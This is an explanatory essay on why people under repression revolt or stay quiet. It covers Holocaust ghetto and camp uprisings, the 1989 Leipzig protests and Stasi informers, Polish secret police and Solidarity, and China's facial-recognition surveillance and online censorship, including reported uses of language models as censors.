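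The Auschwitz prisoners rebelled after learning that the SS was going to kill them. They killed three guards and put Crematorium IV out of use. Jewish women working in a nearby armaments factory had smuggled explosives to the prisoners, and the Germans publicly hanged these women in January 1945. The Auschwitz survivor Hermann Langbein, quoted in Singh's student essay on camp revolts, thought the leaders could keep postponing action because they did not feel in immediate danger of extermination.

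This fits Auschwitz's role as a forced-labour camp as well as a killing centre. Its prisoners included Poles, Roma and Soviet prisoners of war, and many prisoners could hope to outlive the war by keeping quiet. At Treblinka and Sobibór the SS killed nearly everyone on arrival, and the few it kept for work had little reason to think it would let them live. But Auschwitz was also much larger and its prisoners more divided, which would have made a general revolt harder to coordinate even if they had all agreed about the danger. A comparison of three camps cannot separate these two explanations.

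### Judging the threat correctly

*Threat Assessment and Collective-Action Emergence* (Einwohner and Maher, 2011) compares two places where mass resistance occurred, the Warsaw ghetto and Sobibór, with two where it did not, the Łódź ghetto and the death camp at Bełżec. Einwohner and Maher found that mass resistance occurred only when and where Jews correctly assessed the threats they faced. They identified five dimensions of threat: severity, temporality, applicability, malleability and credibility. Taking these words in their ordinary sense, people have to judge how bad the harm will be, when it will come, whether it will reach them, whether anything they do can change it, and whether to believe the reports.

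A mistake about any of these could prevent a revolt. In many ghettos, the Germans made the community set up a Jewish council to carry out their orders. According to Yad Vashem's *Armed Resistance in Krakow and Bialystok*, these councils were convinced that the Germans would not murder all the Jews, because they were an important part of the workforce. The councils could see how severe the threat was but expected it to spare useful workers. This was understandable, since a state fighting a world war had every practical reason to keep people who worked for it. The Zionist and other youth movements, however, concluded that the Germans meant to kill all the Jews.

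The SS also tried to make the threat hard to judge. At Sobibór it often let new arrivals write postcards home saying they were well, and one staff member reportedly promised them a future in a Jewish state in Ukraine.

The timing of German liquidations may help explain when the ghettos rebelled. *The Phoenix Effect of State Repression* (Finkel 2015) found that uprisings were almost always a last resort during the final liquidation of a ghetto, or what people believed was the final liquidation. The Germans chose that date for their own reasons, which could include holidays such as Hitler's birthday, so no one could have worked out the date of an uprising by studying the ghetto's underground.

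The word "correctly" in Einwohner and Maher's finding needs care, because historians know what happened next and the people in the ghettos did not. The reasoning can also become circular if it infers whether people understood the threat from whether they revolted. Avoiding this requires separate evidence of what they believed, such as the diaries of Dawid Sierakowiak, a young man who lived in the Łódź ghetto, or the accounts of Rudolf Reder and Chaim Hirszman, two of the very few survivors of Bełżec. Most of the people who could describe Sobibór after the war were alive because of the revolt there, and a camp without a revolt leaves far fewer witnesses to what its prisoners thought.

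Understanding the threat may not always have been enough, either. In the Vilna ghetto in September 1943, an underground organisation led by Abba Kovner called the population to arms, saying that death was certain and that only armed resistance could save lives and honour. The population did not rise, and Kovner and hundreds of fighters left the ghetto instead. This supports Einwohner and Maher if people did not believe him, but if they believed him and thought that fighting was useless, it shows that people can recognise a lethal threat and still not join a revolt.

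### Families and close ties

People in the ghettos also had families to protect. Soyer (2014), in *We Knew Our Time Had Come*, drew on interviews with Jews who had been in the ghettos of Piotrków, Tarnów and Lachwa. People under extreme oppression normally relied on a small circle of close ties and spent whatever resources they had on protecting it, which left little for collective resistance. In Piotrków and Tarnów, each family seemed to have a better chance of surviving if it looked after itself. In Lachwa, where survival seemed to depend on everyone resisting together, there was a violent uprising.

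In the ghettos, existing ties gave people a reason to stay out of resistance groups, whereas after earthquakes and floods such ties mostly help people start groups. A father who joined the underground risked leaving his children alone, and the Germans might kill them in reprisal. Collective punishment also threatened friends and workmates. According to Singh, after Meir Berliner, a prisoner at Treblinka, fatally stabbed an SS man, the SS killed more than 100 members of Berliner's work detail.

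This may be one reason why the workers in the killing centres revolted. Many had already lost their families, so they had fewer people left to protect. Several Sobibór survivors profiled by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum had lost relatives in the camp. But Soyer studied ghettos, and nobody has compared prisoners who still had relatives alive with those who did not.

### Why some communities had skilled organisers

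People who wanted to fight could do little unless some of them could run a secret organisation for months. Almeida argues more generally that communities need some existing organisation, resources or experience before they can respond to a threat together. Finkel asked where people under Nazi rule had got that experience.

Finkel's answer was earlier selective repression, which targets certain people, such as the members of a banned party. He argued that it leaves some people with the skills to work in secret. If indiscriminate repression of a whole population follows, a community that includes such people is more likely to sustain organised resistance.

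Poland offered a way to test this, because Germany and the Soviet Union divided the country almost equally in 1939. For nearly two years, until Germany invaded eastern Poland too, the Soviet authorities there repressed Zionists, who wanted a Jewish homeland in Palestine. Jewish communists in the region had faced selective repression before the war. Finkel explained in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Resistance in the ghettoes* that in western Poland, which had no such period of Soviet rule, some Jews started organising in 1942, but the Germans killed them before they could learn how.

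His main comparison was of three ghettos. In Białystok, in the east, Zionists with underground experience rebelled and persuaded the communists to join them. In Kraków, in the west, the Zionists wanted to rebel but were weak and unskilled, and never did. In Minsk, which had been in the Soviet Union before the war, the communist-led underground concentrated on getting people out to the forests, where partisans were fighting the Germans. A count of uprisings would miss Minsk, although smuggling people out was also resistance.

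Finkel then collected data on about 1,000 ghettos. He counted only organised, open and armed resistance inside a ghetto, because outsiders would have noticed it even if every fighter died.

| Region (1939 borders) | Ghettos | Uprisings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Poland | 317 | 23 | 7.3% |
| Rest of Poland | 360 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Soviet Union | 328 | 3 | 0.9% |

That makes 30 uprisings. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2000) reported armed resistance in five major ghettos and 45 small ones. Its figure is higher probably because it used a wider definition.

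Finkel also ran a regression on the 339 Polish ghettos for which he had complete data. The odds of an uprising were about 4.4 times as high in the east, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.95 to 20.8, so the data are only just compatible with no difference. Prewar membership of the Zionist Organization predicted uprisings more clearly. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of local membership went with odds about 6.4 times as high, with an interval from 1.5 to 26.7. The intervals are wide because Poland had only 27 uprisings. Neither a ghetto's population nor a wall around it made a statistically significant difference.

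These results fit Finkel's theory, but he had no direct measure of anyone's skills and called the statistics a plausibility test. Zionists may also have rebelled more often because of what they wanted. Finkel noted that they generally preferred a symbolic fight inside the ghetto, even a suicidal one, while communists preferred escape. Kraków helps separate the two explanations because the Zionists there had the same wish to fight but lacked the experience, though it is only one case.

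The east also differed from the west in that German killing squads shot huge numbers of Jews there from 1941, so survivors may have found it easier to believe that the Germans meant to kill everyone. If so, Einwohner and Maher's explanation would predict the same geographic pattern of uprisings as Finkel's. The Soviet figures count against this, since mass shootings took place there too, yet uprisings were as rare as in western Poland. But Finkel warned that the data on Soviet ghettos are too thin to rule out other causes, such as the evacuation of people before the Germans arrived. His regression also leaves out how close each ghetto was to forests or partisans, where rebels could have fled.

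### Who was able to revolt

Most of the people the Nazis murdered never had a chance to organise. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, more than four million Jews had died by the end of 1942, before any of the three camp revolts. In Sobibór's first 90 days, the staff murdered 90,000 to 100,000 people, most of whom had no time to learn where they were, let alone meet others and make a plan. The rebels came from the few hundred the SS had kept alive to work.

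People in the ghettos had more time, and underground movements developed in about 100 ghettos. There may have been more underground groups, because the Germans sometimes killed every member of a group, leaving nobody to report that it had existed. The threat was lethal in almost all the ghettos in Finkel's data, but only about 3% had an uprising, so predicting revolt from the severity of the threat would nearly always have been wrong.

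The number of rebels who survived also does not fully measure a revolt's harms or achievements. The killing at Sobibór stopped after the revolt, but Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had already decided to stop the murders and turn the site into a concentration camp. The SS murdered the prisoners who had not escaped. Then, on 3 November 1943, it shot Jewish workers across the Lublin district, including 18,400 people at the Majdanek camp. The National WWII Museum attributes these massacres to Himmler's fear of further revolts. But the SS might have killed these workers even without the Sobibór revolt, since it had been killing Jewish workers in other places where there had been no revolt.

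## East Germany and Poland: mass protest in states full of informers

People who defied the communist governments of East Germany and Poland in the 1980s risked losing a job or university place or spending time in prison, but seldom death. The person who reported them was often a friend or colleague. Both countries still saw enormous protests. By 1981 about a quarter of Poland's population had joined Solidarity (Solidarność), the country's first independent trade union under communism. East Germany had seen no mass demonstrations since 1953, but crowds filled the centre of Leipzig in the autumn of 1989, and the Berlin Wall fell weeks later.

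### What the Stasi knew and what it missed

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, expanded greatly after a national uprising in June 1953. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) puts its regular staff in the 1980s at around 85,000 (0.5% of the population) and its unofficial informers at 142,000 (0.84%), together about one resident in 75.

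The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly met a Stasi officer to report on people they knew. The Stasi chose them and generally turned volunteers away. It rarely had to force anyone, since some agreed out of conviction and others for help with their careers. It also tapped about two million telephone conversations.

The Stasi could use what it learned against people without going to court. Universities rejected students it suspected, and employers dismissed suspected workers or passed them over for promotion. Relatives of dissidents were punished too. The Stasi also often spread partly true stories to ruin people's reputations.

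Most East Germans knew that informers were everywhere. Lichter and colleagues quote a historian who wrote that this knowledge prevented independent discussion "in all but the smallest groups". Those small groups turned out to be important in Leipzig.

Informers can find out what a group is planning, but they are much less useful when nobody has a plan. On 24 September 1989, Leipzig's opposition groups met the leaders of several new civil rights organisations to coordinate their work. According to Pollack (2019), they arranged to meet again on 22 October. By then the protests had grown to 300,000 people and Erich Honecker, the head of the ruling party, had resigned. Edelbert Richter, a prominent opposition figure, had expected the organisations to grow slowly and perhaps work underground for a long time. Even a complete report of the September meeting would have given the Stasi little warning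 of the protests two weeks later.

The size of the protests also made it hard to punish everyone who took part. If Leipzig, with 530,000 inhabitants, had informers at the national rate, it had about 4,500, who could have named many people in a large crowd. But ruining a career or a reputation took an officer's attention. Officers could do this to a few hundred dissidents, but doing it to tens of thousands of people at once was much harder. An authority must also survive to punish people afterwards. In late 1989 the Stasi was destroying its files, and protesters saved much of the material by occupying its offices.

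### From a prayer meeting to a mass march

A small congregation had met at St Nicholas's Church in Leipzig every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace. East Germany's church leaders had come to terms with the state, but Berliner Zeitung (2025) describes how churches also gave room to environmental and peace groups, including secular ones.

The prayers ran from five to six o'clock, and the church was close to Karl-Marx-Platz, a large square in the city centre. Afterwards people walked to the square, where those who had not been to church joined them. Anyone in Leipzig who wanted to protest therefore knew when and where to go, and nobody had to send out invitations that the Stasi could intercept.

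People had new reasons to protest that year. In May, members of the opposition discovered that the government had falsified the local election results. Over the summer, tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West, many across Hungary's border with Austria. Between 1962 and 1988, only about 0.1% of the population had emigrated each year.

Emigration can weaken protest, because the people who leave are often the most discontented, and those who stay can hope to leave too. A much-cited 1993 analysis, listed in civilresistance.info's *German Democratic Republic*, contrasts emigration with resistance inside the country. In 1989 the exodus probably helped the protests, because everyone could see it. With each report of more departures, those still at home learned that many of their neighbours had been hiding what they wanted. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* describes about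 1,200 people at St Nicholas's on 4 September, with banners calling for "An open country with free people".

The usual attendance figures rise very quickly from there.

| Monday in 1989 | Usual figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | people gathered at the church with banners |
| 2 October | 25,000 | police dispersed the crowd violently |
| 9 October | 70,000 | armed units withdrew |
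| 16 October | 120,000 | the protests continued |
| 6 November | over 300,000 | turnout reached its peak |

Several of these figures are unreliable. In *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹* ("The production of historical 'facts'"), Opp (2012) traced the 70,000 to four members of the opposition who were in the parish office when journalists rang for a number. One suggested 50,000 and another 90,000, so they settled on a figure in between. They did the same on later Mondays, after looking at the march from a bicycle. A journalist in Berlin kept telling them there must be more people than the week before, and they gave him a higher figure.

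Opp had doubted the figure of 70,000 because a survey of Leipzig residents implied a far larger crowd. Of the 1,225 people who gave a valid answer, 320, or 26%, said they had marched on 9 October. He and a colleague then measured the area where people had stood, which came to 41,500 square metres. Photographs suggested three or four people per square metre, so he put the crowd at between 124,500 and 166,000.

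Opp's estimate has weaknesses too. Photographs tend to show the fullest part of a square, and people who had marched may have been more willing to be interviewed about it. Opp had respondents write their answers and seal them in envelopes, so they had less reason to boast to the interviewer. He was probably right that the real number was higher, but 166,000 may be too many.

### Why nobody fired on 9 October

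The people who marched that evening had good reason to expect bloodshed. Police had used violence the Monday before, and in June the East German government had supported China's violent suppression of its democracy movement. According to *9 October in Leipzig*, people heard warnings at work and school to stay out of the centre, and rumours of tanks and an order to shoot.

In *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*, Wolfgang Schneider, who was there, wrote that the armed units retreated at about 6:25pm because of the size of the crowd. He thought a broadcast appeal helped to keep the day peaceful but was not decisive.

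The size of the crowd can't fully explain the restraint in Leipzig, because soldiers in Beijing had fired on larger crowds that spring. According to the introduction to Schneider's account, local leaders had prepared for violence but opted for restraint. The marchers made that easier by chanting "No violence!" and giving the police no pretext. Fear may also have affected the security forces. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) quotes a Stasi member who said that his side was more afraid of the people than the people had reason to be of the Stasi.

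The first people to arrive were safe only because enough others joined them and the authorities held back. They had to set out before they could be sure that either would happen.

### Friends who went together

Opp's survey was part of a larger project on why people joined the protests. The researchers interviewed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents in November and December 1990 and, separately, 209 members of opposition groups. In *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, Opp and Gern (1993) used the survey to test which incentives were associated with joining the demonstrations between May and October 1989.

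The only incentive that had a major effect on whether people joined was political discontent combined with the belief that their own participation would make a difference. How much repression they had expected did not matter. The opposition groups could not change what the rest of the population stood to gain or lose, and even their own members had only weak incentives to take part. The incentives were concentrated among groups of friends, which Opp and Gern concluded were the most important setting in which citizens mobilised.

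They explained the large crowds with a "spontaneous coordination model", in which discontented people, alone or with friends, each worked out that others like them would be in the city centre on a Monday evening. Dale's *Who were 'the people'?* quotes a protester whose best memory was of walking into the crowd "completely alone".

The survey took place a year after the events, when everyone knew the outcome. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, a review of the book that came out of the project, Lohmann (1997) called the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling". She doubted that people would have claimed the same influence over events if the revolution had failed. The same doubt applies to their memories of fear.

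The finding about repression is also easy to misread, because the survey compared people within one city who had all heard much the same rumours. If everyone was equally frightened, fear could not explain why some went and others stayed at home, even if it kept the whole city quiet for years. Repression may also have deterred some people and angered others, leaving no overall effect. The researchers did not trace how friends and relatives brought each other along, which they conceded would take a network study that was too expensive. People who already meant to march may simply have had friends who felt the same.

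### What people learned from the turnout

Opp and his colleagues thought people join protests partly because they overestimate their own influence. Lohmann replied that people can have reason to protest without making this mistake, and gave a small example. Ten people live under a regime that will fall if at least three of them revolt. Its fall is worth 1 to each of them. Each person would lose a private amount by taking part, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

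A person's participation changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other nine take part. Suppose that everyone with a cost below some cutoff c joins. The chance that exactly two of the nine others do so is 36c²(1−c)⁷, where 36 is the number of ways to pick two people from nine. Someone whose cost is exactly c must be indifferent between joining and staying at home, so

36c²(1−c)⁷ = c.

This has three solutions: 0, about 0.036 and about 0.282. The same ten people, with the same grievances and no mistaken beliefs, may each have a 0%, 3.6% or 28.2% chance of revolting, depending on what they expect of each other. The regime falls less than 1% of the time in the second case and about 57% of the time in the third. If people overestimate their influence by a tenth, the 28.2% chance of revolting rises to 29.7%, but the 3.6% chance falls to 3.2%, so overconfidence does not always help a revolt.

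The example becomes less convincing as the crowd grows, because one person among 100,000 almost never decides the outcome. Lohmann acknowledged that turnouts in the thousands or millions challenge this kind of theory.

Lohmann's earlier paper, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which fell into five cycles. She interpreted them as an informational cascade that made public some of what people privately knew about how bad the regime was. On this theory, a march's effect depends on how its turnout compares with what people expected. If everyone expects 500 people and 5,000 come, they learn a great deal. If they expect 120,000 and only 100,000 come, the movement may start to look weaker. The effect also depends on who marches, because the presence of moderates suggests that discontent is widespread, while the presence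 of known dissidents reveals little.

The cascade fits the rapid growth in September and October, but so do two other explanations. People may have joined because a larger crowd was safer, as in Granovetter's model, or because their friends had started going. Some of the later cycles took place after the communist government had gone, when few people needed a crowd for protection, so changes in turnout then probably had causes other than safety.

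The guesswork in the parish office is a more awkward problem for any test that relies on published attendance figures, since some of those figures rose partly because a journalist expected them to. The cascade could still have happened, because people at home could respond only to the turnout they heard about, but some of the information that spread through East Germany would then have been wrong.

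### More secret police, more protest?

In Leipzig, people protested despite dense surveillance. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2022) investigates whether surveillance itself can cause protest, using declassified files from Upper Silesia, an industrial region in southern Poland.

Of the region's 297 municipalities, 49 had at least one secret police officer at some point between 1945 and 1989. Hager and Krakowski compared the number of officers with 276 Solidarity strikes and protests between 1980 and 1986. They also measured quieter resistance, which they called sabotage, using low output per resident on the Saturdays when the government required "voluntary" work. Many people signed the attendance list and then did very little, and officials recorded the value of the work in each place from 1975 to 1979.

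Each additional secret police officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage. In comparisons between years within the same municipality, the figure for protest rose to 0.16. But this correlation could appear because the secret police sent officers to places where they expected trouble.

The study deals with that problem by looking at where priests who became informers had been posted. In the early years of communist rule, the secret police blackmailed or persuaded some Catholic priests to spy, and these priests helped recruit more informers. The Church had usually posted its priests to fill vacancies, without knowing which would give in. If so, some places got more surveillance by chance, and any later difference in protest would be due to the surveillance. The method works only if these priests affected protest three decades later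 solely through the spy network.

The first results seemed to confirm that surveillance caused protest, but Hager and Krakowski (2024) reported in a correction that they had left the control variables out of the second stage of the calculation. The table gives the effect of one more officer in standard deviations, with its standard error.

| Outcome | First published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | +0.154 | +0.038 (0.050) |
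| Sabotage | −0.128 | −0.171 (0.048) |

The corrected effect on protest is no longer statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.06 to +0.14, so surveillance may have had no effect, or one as large as the simple correlation suggested. Hager and Krakowski pointed out that the sample was small and that this was only one of several tests. But it was the test meant to rule out that officers had gone where trouble was likely, so the claim that surveillance provoked open protest is now considerably weaker, though the finding that sabotage fell still holds.

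### Anger, suspicion and proof of loyalty

Hager and Krakowski also conducted 20 interviews and collected 62 testimonies from dissidents to find out how surveillance might lead to protest. Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with surveillance in the testimonies. Some interviewees said anger had helped them overcome their fear.

Suspicion could push people into the open too. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977, he did not know that it sheltered an opposition group, and the group suspected him of being an agent. The group asked him to join a public hunger strike and accepted him once he agreed. An informer would have found this hard to do, so the demand helped the group decide whom to trust.

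Students at the university in Katowice went further and made their opposition public, with their names on a notice board, reasoning that this would make it harder to conspire against them. The secret police acknowledged in reports from the time that informers at the university had become less important and were sending in fewer denunciations. Such publicity protects a group from infiltration but not from arrest, so it probably works best where the authorities are reluctant to arrest everyone named.

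These testimonies come from people who resisted, so the collection would not include someone whom surveillance had scared away from politics in 1975. Even so, one dissident recalled that many people had been afraid to read the underground press, and friends described a union activist who stopped his work completely after his first encounters with the secret police.

The explanation for the fall in sabotage is less convincing. Hager and Krakowski argue that protesters policed themselves, and that Solidarity's leaders kept members from shirking on Saturdays so that the government could not dismiss them as idlers. But the sabotage data end in 1979, a year before Solidarity began. They reply that the places that protested in the 1980s had also protested more in the 1970s. A simpler explanation is that people worked harder when more police were nearby. However, sabotage was also lower where officers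 had no instructions to monitor it, and the interviewees did not mention fear as a reason.

### What informers did to trust

Lichter and colleagues studied the lasting effects of Stasi surveillance. They used a long-running survey that first included East Germans in June 1990, and matched respondents to the county where they had lived just before the Wall fell. In 2003 and 2008, respondents reported how much they trusted strangers.

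Their comparison was possible because the central government in Berlin made nearly all policy, but the Stasi let each district office decide how to watch its own territory. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border should therefore have been alike in most respects, though one might have had many more informers. The researchers also predicted each county's informer density from the rest of its district, which reduced the influence of local reasons for recruiting, such as an important factory.

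On average, informers who actively spied made up 0.38% of a county's population, ranging from 0.12% to 1.03%. An increase of one standard deviation in this share, or about 0.14 percentage points, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation. It also made people more willing to retaliate when treated badly and less interested in politics, and their incomes were about €84 a month lower. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch later published the trust finding in a peer-reviewed journal.

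That is a modest effect for a typical difference between counties. If it were proportional across the whole range, people in the most heavily infiltrated county would score about two thirds of a standard deviation lower than those in the least infiltrated, a substantial gap. However, some district offices may have recruited more informers because they faced stronger opposition, and a border comparison does not fully remove this bias. The survey also has no measure of trust from before the Stasi existed.

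It also doesn't show when the trust was lost. After reunification, a new agency gave citizens access to the Stasi's records, and many could find out who had informed on them. Some of the distrust may date from those discoveries. In that case the informers would still be the cause, but the distrust would have come too late to affect the protests of 1989.

### How the same surveillance can do both

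Surveillance can make people angry enough to protest even while it makes them trust each other less, because a single march needs much less trust than a lasting organisation. On 9 October, someone in Leipzig could go with two old friends to a square where a crowd was likely to gather. They did not need to know whether the stranger beside them was an informer, because they were not telling him any secrets. People who want to build a party or a union have to share money, plans and names with people they have only just met. The Stasi's informers seem to have damaged this kind of trust. That may be one reason East Germany's opposition groups stayed small, though Poland had informers too and still produced Solidarity.

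Anger can turn into protest within days if people have an outlet for it, whereas distrust builds up over years and may outlast the police force that caused it. Hager and Krakowski thought that without Solidarity, anger in Poland might have led only to a few spontaneous protests, as it had in the 1970s. Spying could therefore provoke people to protest while also making it harder for them to form a movement.

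The evidence for this account comes from two studies. The Polish study counted police officers and measured protest, while the German study counted informers and measured trust, so neither shows both effects in the same place. Both compared people under heavy surveillance with people under somewhat less of it. A stronger test would check whether the East German counties with the most informers had more or fewer demonstrations in 1989, and whether the people who marched there had already lost trust in others.

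Hager and Krakowski suggested that digital surveillance is less likely to provoke resistance, although they called this speculative. It is harder to notice, people can partly escape it by staying offline, and it does not require informers, so dissidents have less reason to prove their loyalty to each other. These reasons apply better to the monitoring of messages than to street cameras, which are visible and hard to avoid. Software might also harm trust between friends less than informers do, and it was groups of friends who filled the square in Leipzig.

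## China: facial recognition purchases and the protests of November 2022

Chinese police can identify some of the people at a meeting using cameras and software that matches faces to identity records. The Stasi needed an informer for this. Chinese police have bought so much of this software that economists could use the purchase records to test whether it reduces unrest. Those records end in 2019. In November 2022, people in several of China's most heavily monitored cities protested against a national policy, and some called for the country's leader to resign, which almost never happens there.

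### Whether police software reduces unrest

As in the Polish study of secret police, a simple comparison of places would mislead, because police buy equipment where they have had trouble. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) first measures how police purchases respond to unrest, then uses the weather to estimate what the purchases achieved.

The researchers counted 9,267 events of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 using GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms. Police and other public security agencies signed 28,023 of these deals, and other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, signed 6,557. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at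 least 30 million people, roughly the population of the whole province.

The study compares prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its police signed about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition contracts in the following quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police were probably reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

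Weather is useful because it affects whether people gather, and the police can't control the weather. The researchers took 18 daily measurements, including rain, wind and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone was a poor predictor, but it did much better when combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, presumably because bad weather makes no difference in a city where nobody was going to protest.

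The last step was to ask whether weather that usually brings unrest brings less of it where the police already have more AI. In simplified form, the equation is

unrest = β₁ × AI stock + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI stock) + controls.

"AI stock" is the facial recognition that police had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest expected from the weather. The controls remove lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country. If the software suppresses unrest, β₃ should be negative. The table gives the baseline estimates in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets.

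| What the prefecture had bought | Effect of the weather on unrest (β₂) | Change in that effect with one standard deviation more (β₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.918 (0.161) | −0.227 (0.115) |
| Police AI together with cameras | 0.911 (0.159) | −0.569 (0.228) |
| AI for other public bodies | 0.938 (0.168) | −0.044 (0.030) |

One standard deviation more police AI therefore cuts the effect of the weather by about a quarter. AI and cameras together cut it by about 60%, while cameras without the software make no clear difference. The estimate for police AI alone is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but it is significant in versions that control for population.

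The software seems to have reduced unrest mainly when conditions favoured protest. In a quarter with average weather, one standard deviation more police AI went with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, a negligible difference. For AI and cameras together, prefectures that had bought more had about 0.25 standard deviations more unrest in average weather. They had less only when the weather was more than 0.43 standard deviations above average (0.246 divided by 0.569). This is probably because police bought the most where trouble was growing, and using weather in the analysis has not completely removed that bias.

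Another worry is that prefectures that buy a lot of AI may simply be richer or better run. The bottom row of the table is a placebo test for this, using AI that hospitals and schools bought, which should not affect protests. The placebo estimate is about a fifth the size of the estimate for police AI and is not statistically significant. This supports the researchers' interpretation only moderately, because the placebo estimate is also negative and the two margins of error overlap. The researchers also found no sign that past unrest could by itself explain why some places responded less to the weather.

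The study can't show whether the software works by frightening people into staying at home or by helping police find the organisers first. Buying AI did change police staffing. A year later, departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. With fewer officers on patrol, there are fewer people who might refuse an order to confront a crowd, though the police still needed analysts.

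### What a news count can miss

Only about one in four events in the data were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for policy change, and threats, such as threats to boycott. Events were also very unevenly spread. Prefectures averaged 2.4 events per quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few prefectures and quarters may have had a large influence on the results.

The Chinese state also controls the country's media, so news reports could miss some unrest. Beraja and colleagues respond that the authorities have generally not targeted news of local unrest for censorship, and that some scholars think such reports help the central government learn what local officials are hiding. Their results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. Their count of events was also close to one from Radio Free Asia.

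These checks make it less likely that censorship explains the whole result. They don't address the possibility that police with better software break up gatherings before any journalist hears of them, which would lower the count even though people had still come out to protest.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI supplies part of the Chinese state's coercive power, but they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja said the evidence suggests that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest", which fits the numbers if "chilling" means reducing unrest rather than preventing it.

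### What the censors removed

Facial recognition affects people who go out to protest, while censorship can keep people from learning that others would join them. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) tested whether censors mainly removed criticism of the state or posts connected with collective action.

In the first half of 2011, the researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors had read them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. The researchers collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed about 13% of posts on average, usually within a day. The sensitivity of the topic made surprisingly little difference, as censors removed 24% of posts on the topics the researchers had rated most sensitive and 16% on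 the least sensitive.

Sudden bursts of discussion affected censorship much more. The researchers found 87 bursts and identified the event behind each. When the event involved a protest, or someone who had organised one before, the share of posts that censors removed was 27 percentage points higher during the burst than outside it. The share was 1 point lower during bursts about government policies and 4 points lower during bursts about other news. Censors removed posts about protests whether the posts supported or attacked the government.

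One of the most heavily censored events was a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, which had nothing to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour had spread there that the iodine in salt protected people against radiation. Censors also removed posts on a local website supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had the central government's support and a record of organising people.

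That study missed any post that a website blocked before publishing it. So in 2013 King, Pan and Roberts ran an experiment, which they reported in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They opened accounts on 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 original posts, some about current protests and some about other news, with versions for and against the government. One of the protests was by villagers in Fujian who had lost farmland to a golf course. The researchers assigned the posts to accounts at random.

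Writing about a protest instead of another current event raised the probability of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points. Criticising the government made no clear difference, even in posts that named leaders. The researchers took this as support for a theory that censors leave criticism online partly because the leadership can learn from it which local officials people are angry with.

The system needed a lot of labour. Two thirds of the sites automatically held back at least some posts for review, apparently by matching keywords. This method was so crude that it caught slightly more posts in favour of the government than against it, and people had to correct the mistakes. The researchers also set up their own Chinese social media site, and their suppliers advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From that ratio they estimated that companies employed 50,000 to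 75,000 censors, not counting those who worked for the government.

These results describe China more than a decade ago, and neither study could measure how much people chose not to write. The rules may have broadened since. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), a quarterly count of protests, reports that on 12 February 2026 China's internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". An angry post about a minister could fall under that rule even if nobody was planning to protest.

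### Language models as censors

In 2013 King and colleagues thought no known software could come near the accuracy of human censors. Language models can classify posts by meaning without a list of banned words, so they could plausibly do much of the reading that once needed tens of thousands of people.

There is some evidence that people in China are trying this. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently prepared to help a language model flag sensitive posts. The priority topics included pollution, food safety, financial fraud and labour disputes, all of which can lead to protests, but also political satire. The leak did not show who built the system or whether it was in use. A month earlier, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on the code and sales material for a monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool searched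 foreign social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and sent reports to the Chinese authorities.

Chinese rules also restrict what chatbots may write. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) reports that China's "AI safety" framework treats departures from the Communist Party's account of events as a safety risk. Developers have to control this risk in the training data and in the model's behaviour. Someone who asks such a chatbot about a protest may therefore get no useful answer, and there is no deleted post to show that anything is missing.

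None of this shows how much language models are now used for censorship, or whether they censor better than people do. A model that works well on familiar subjects may miss a symbol that protesters adopted the same day, such as the blank sheets of paper they held up in November 2022.

### Lockdowns and neighbours

For almost three years, the Chinese government tried to stop every outbreak of Covid-19 with mass testing, quarantine centres and lockdowns of housing compounds or whole cities. The policy had wide support at first, when it kept deaths very low. By 2022 the virus was spreading too easily for short lockdowns to work. Shanghai, a city of 25 million, spent about two months in lockdown that spring, and many residents had trouble getting food.

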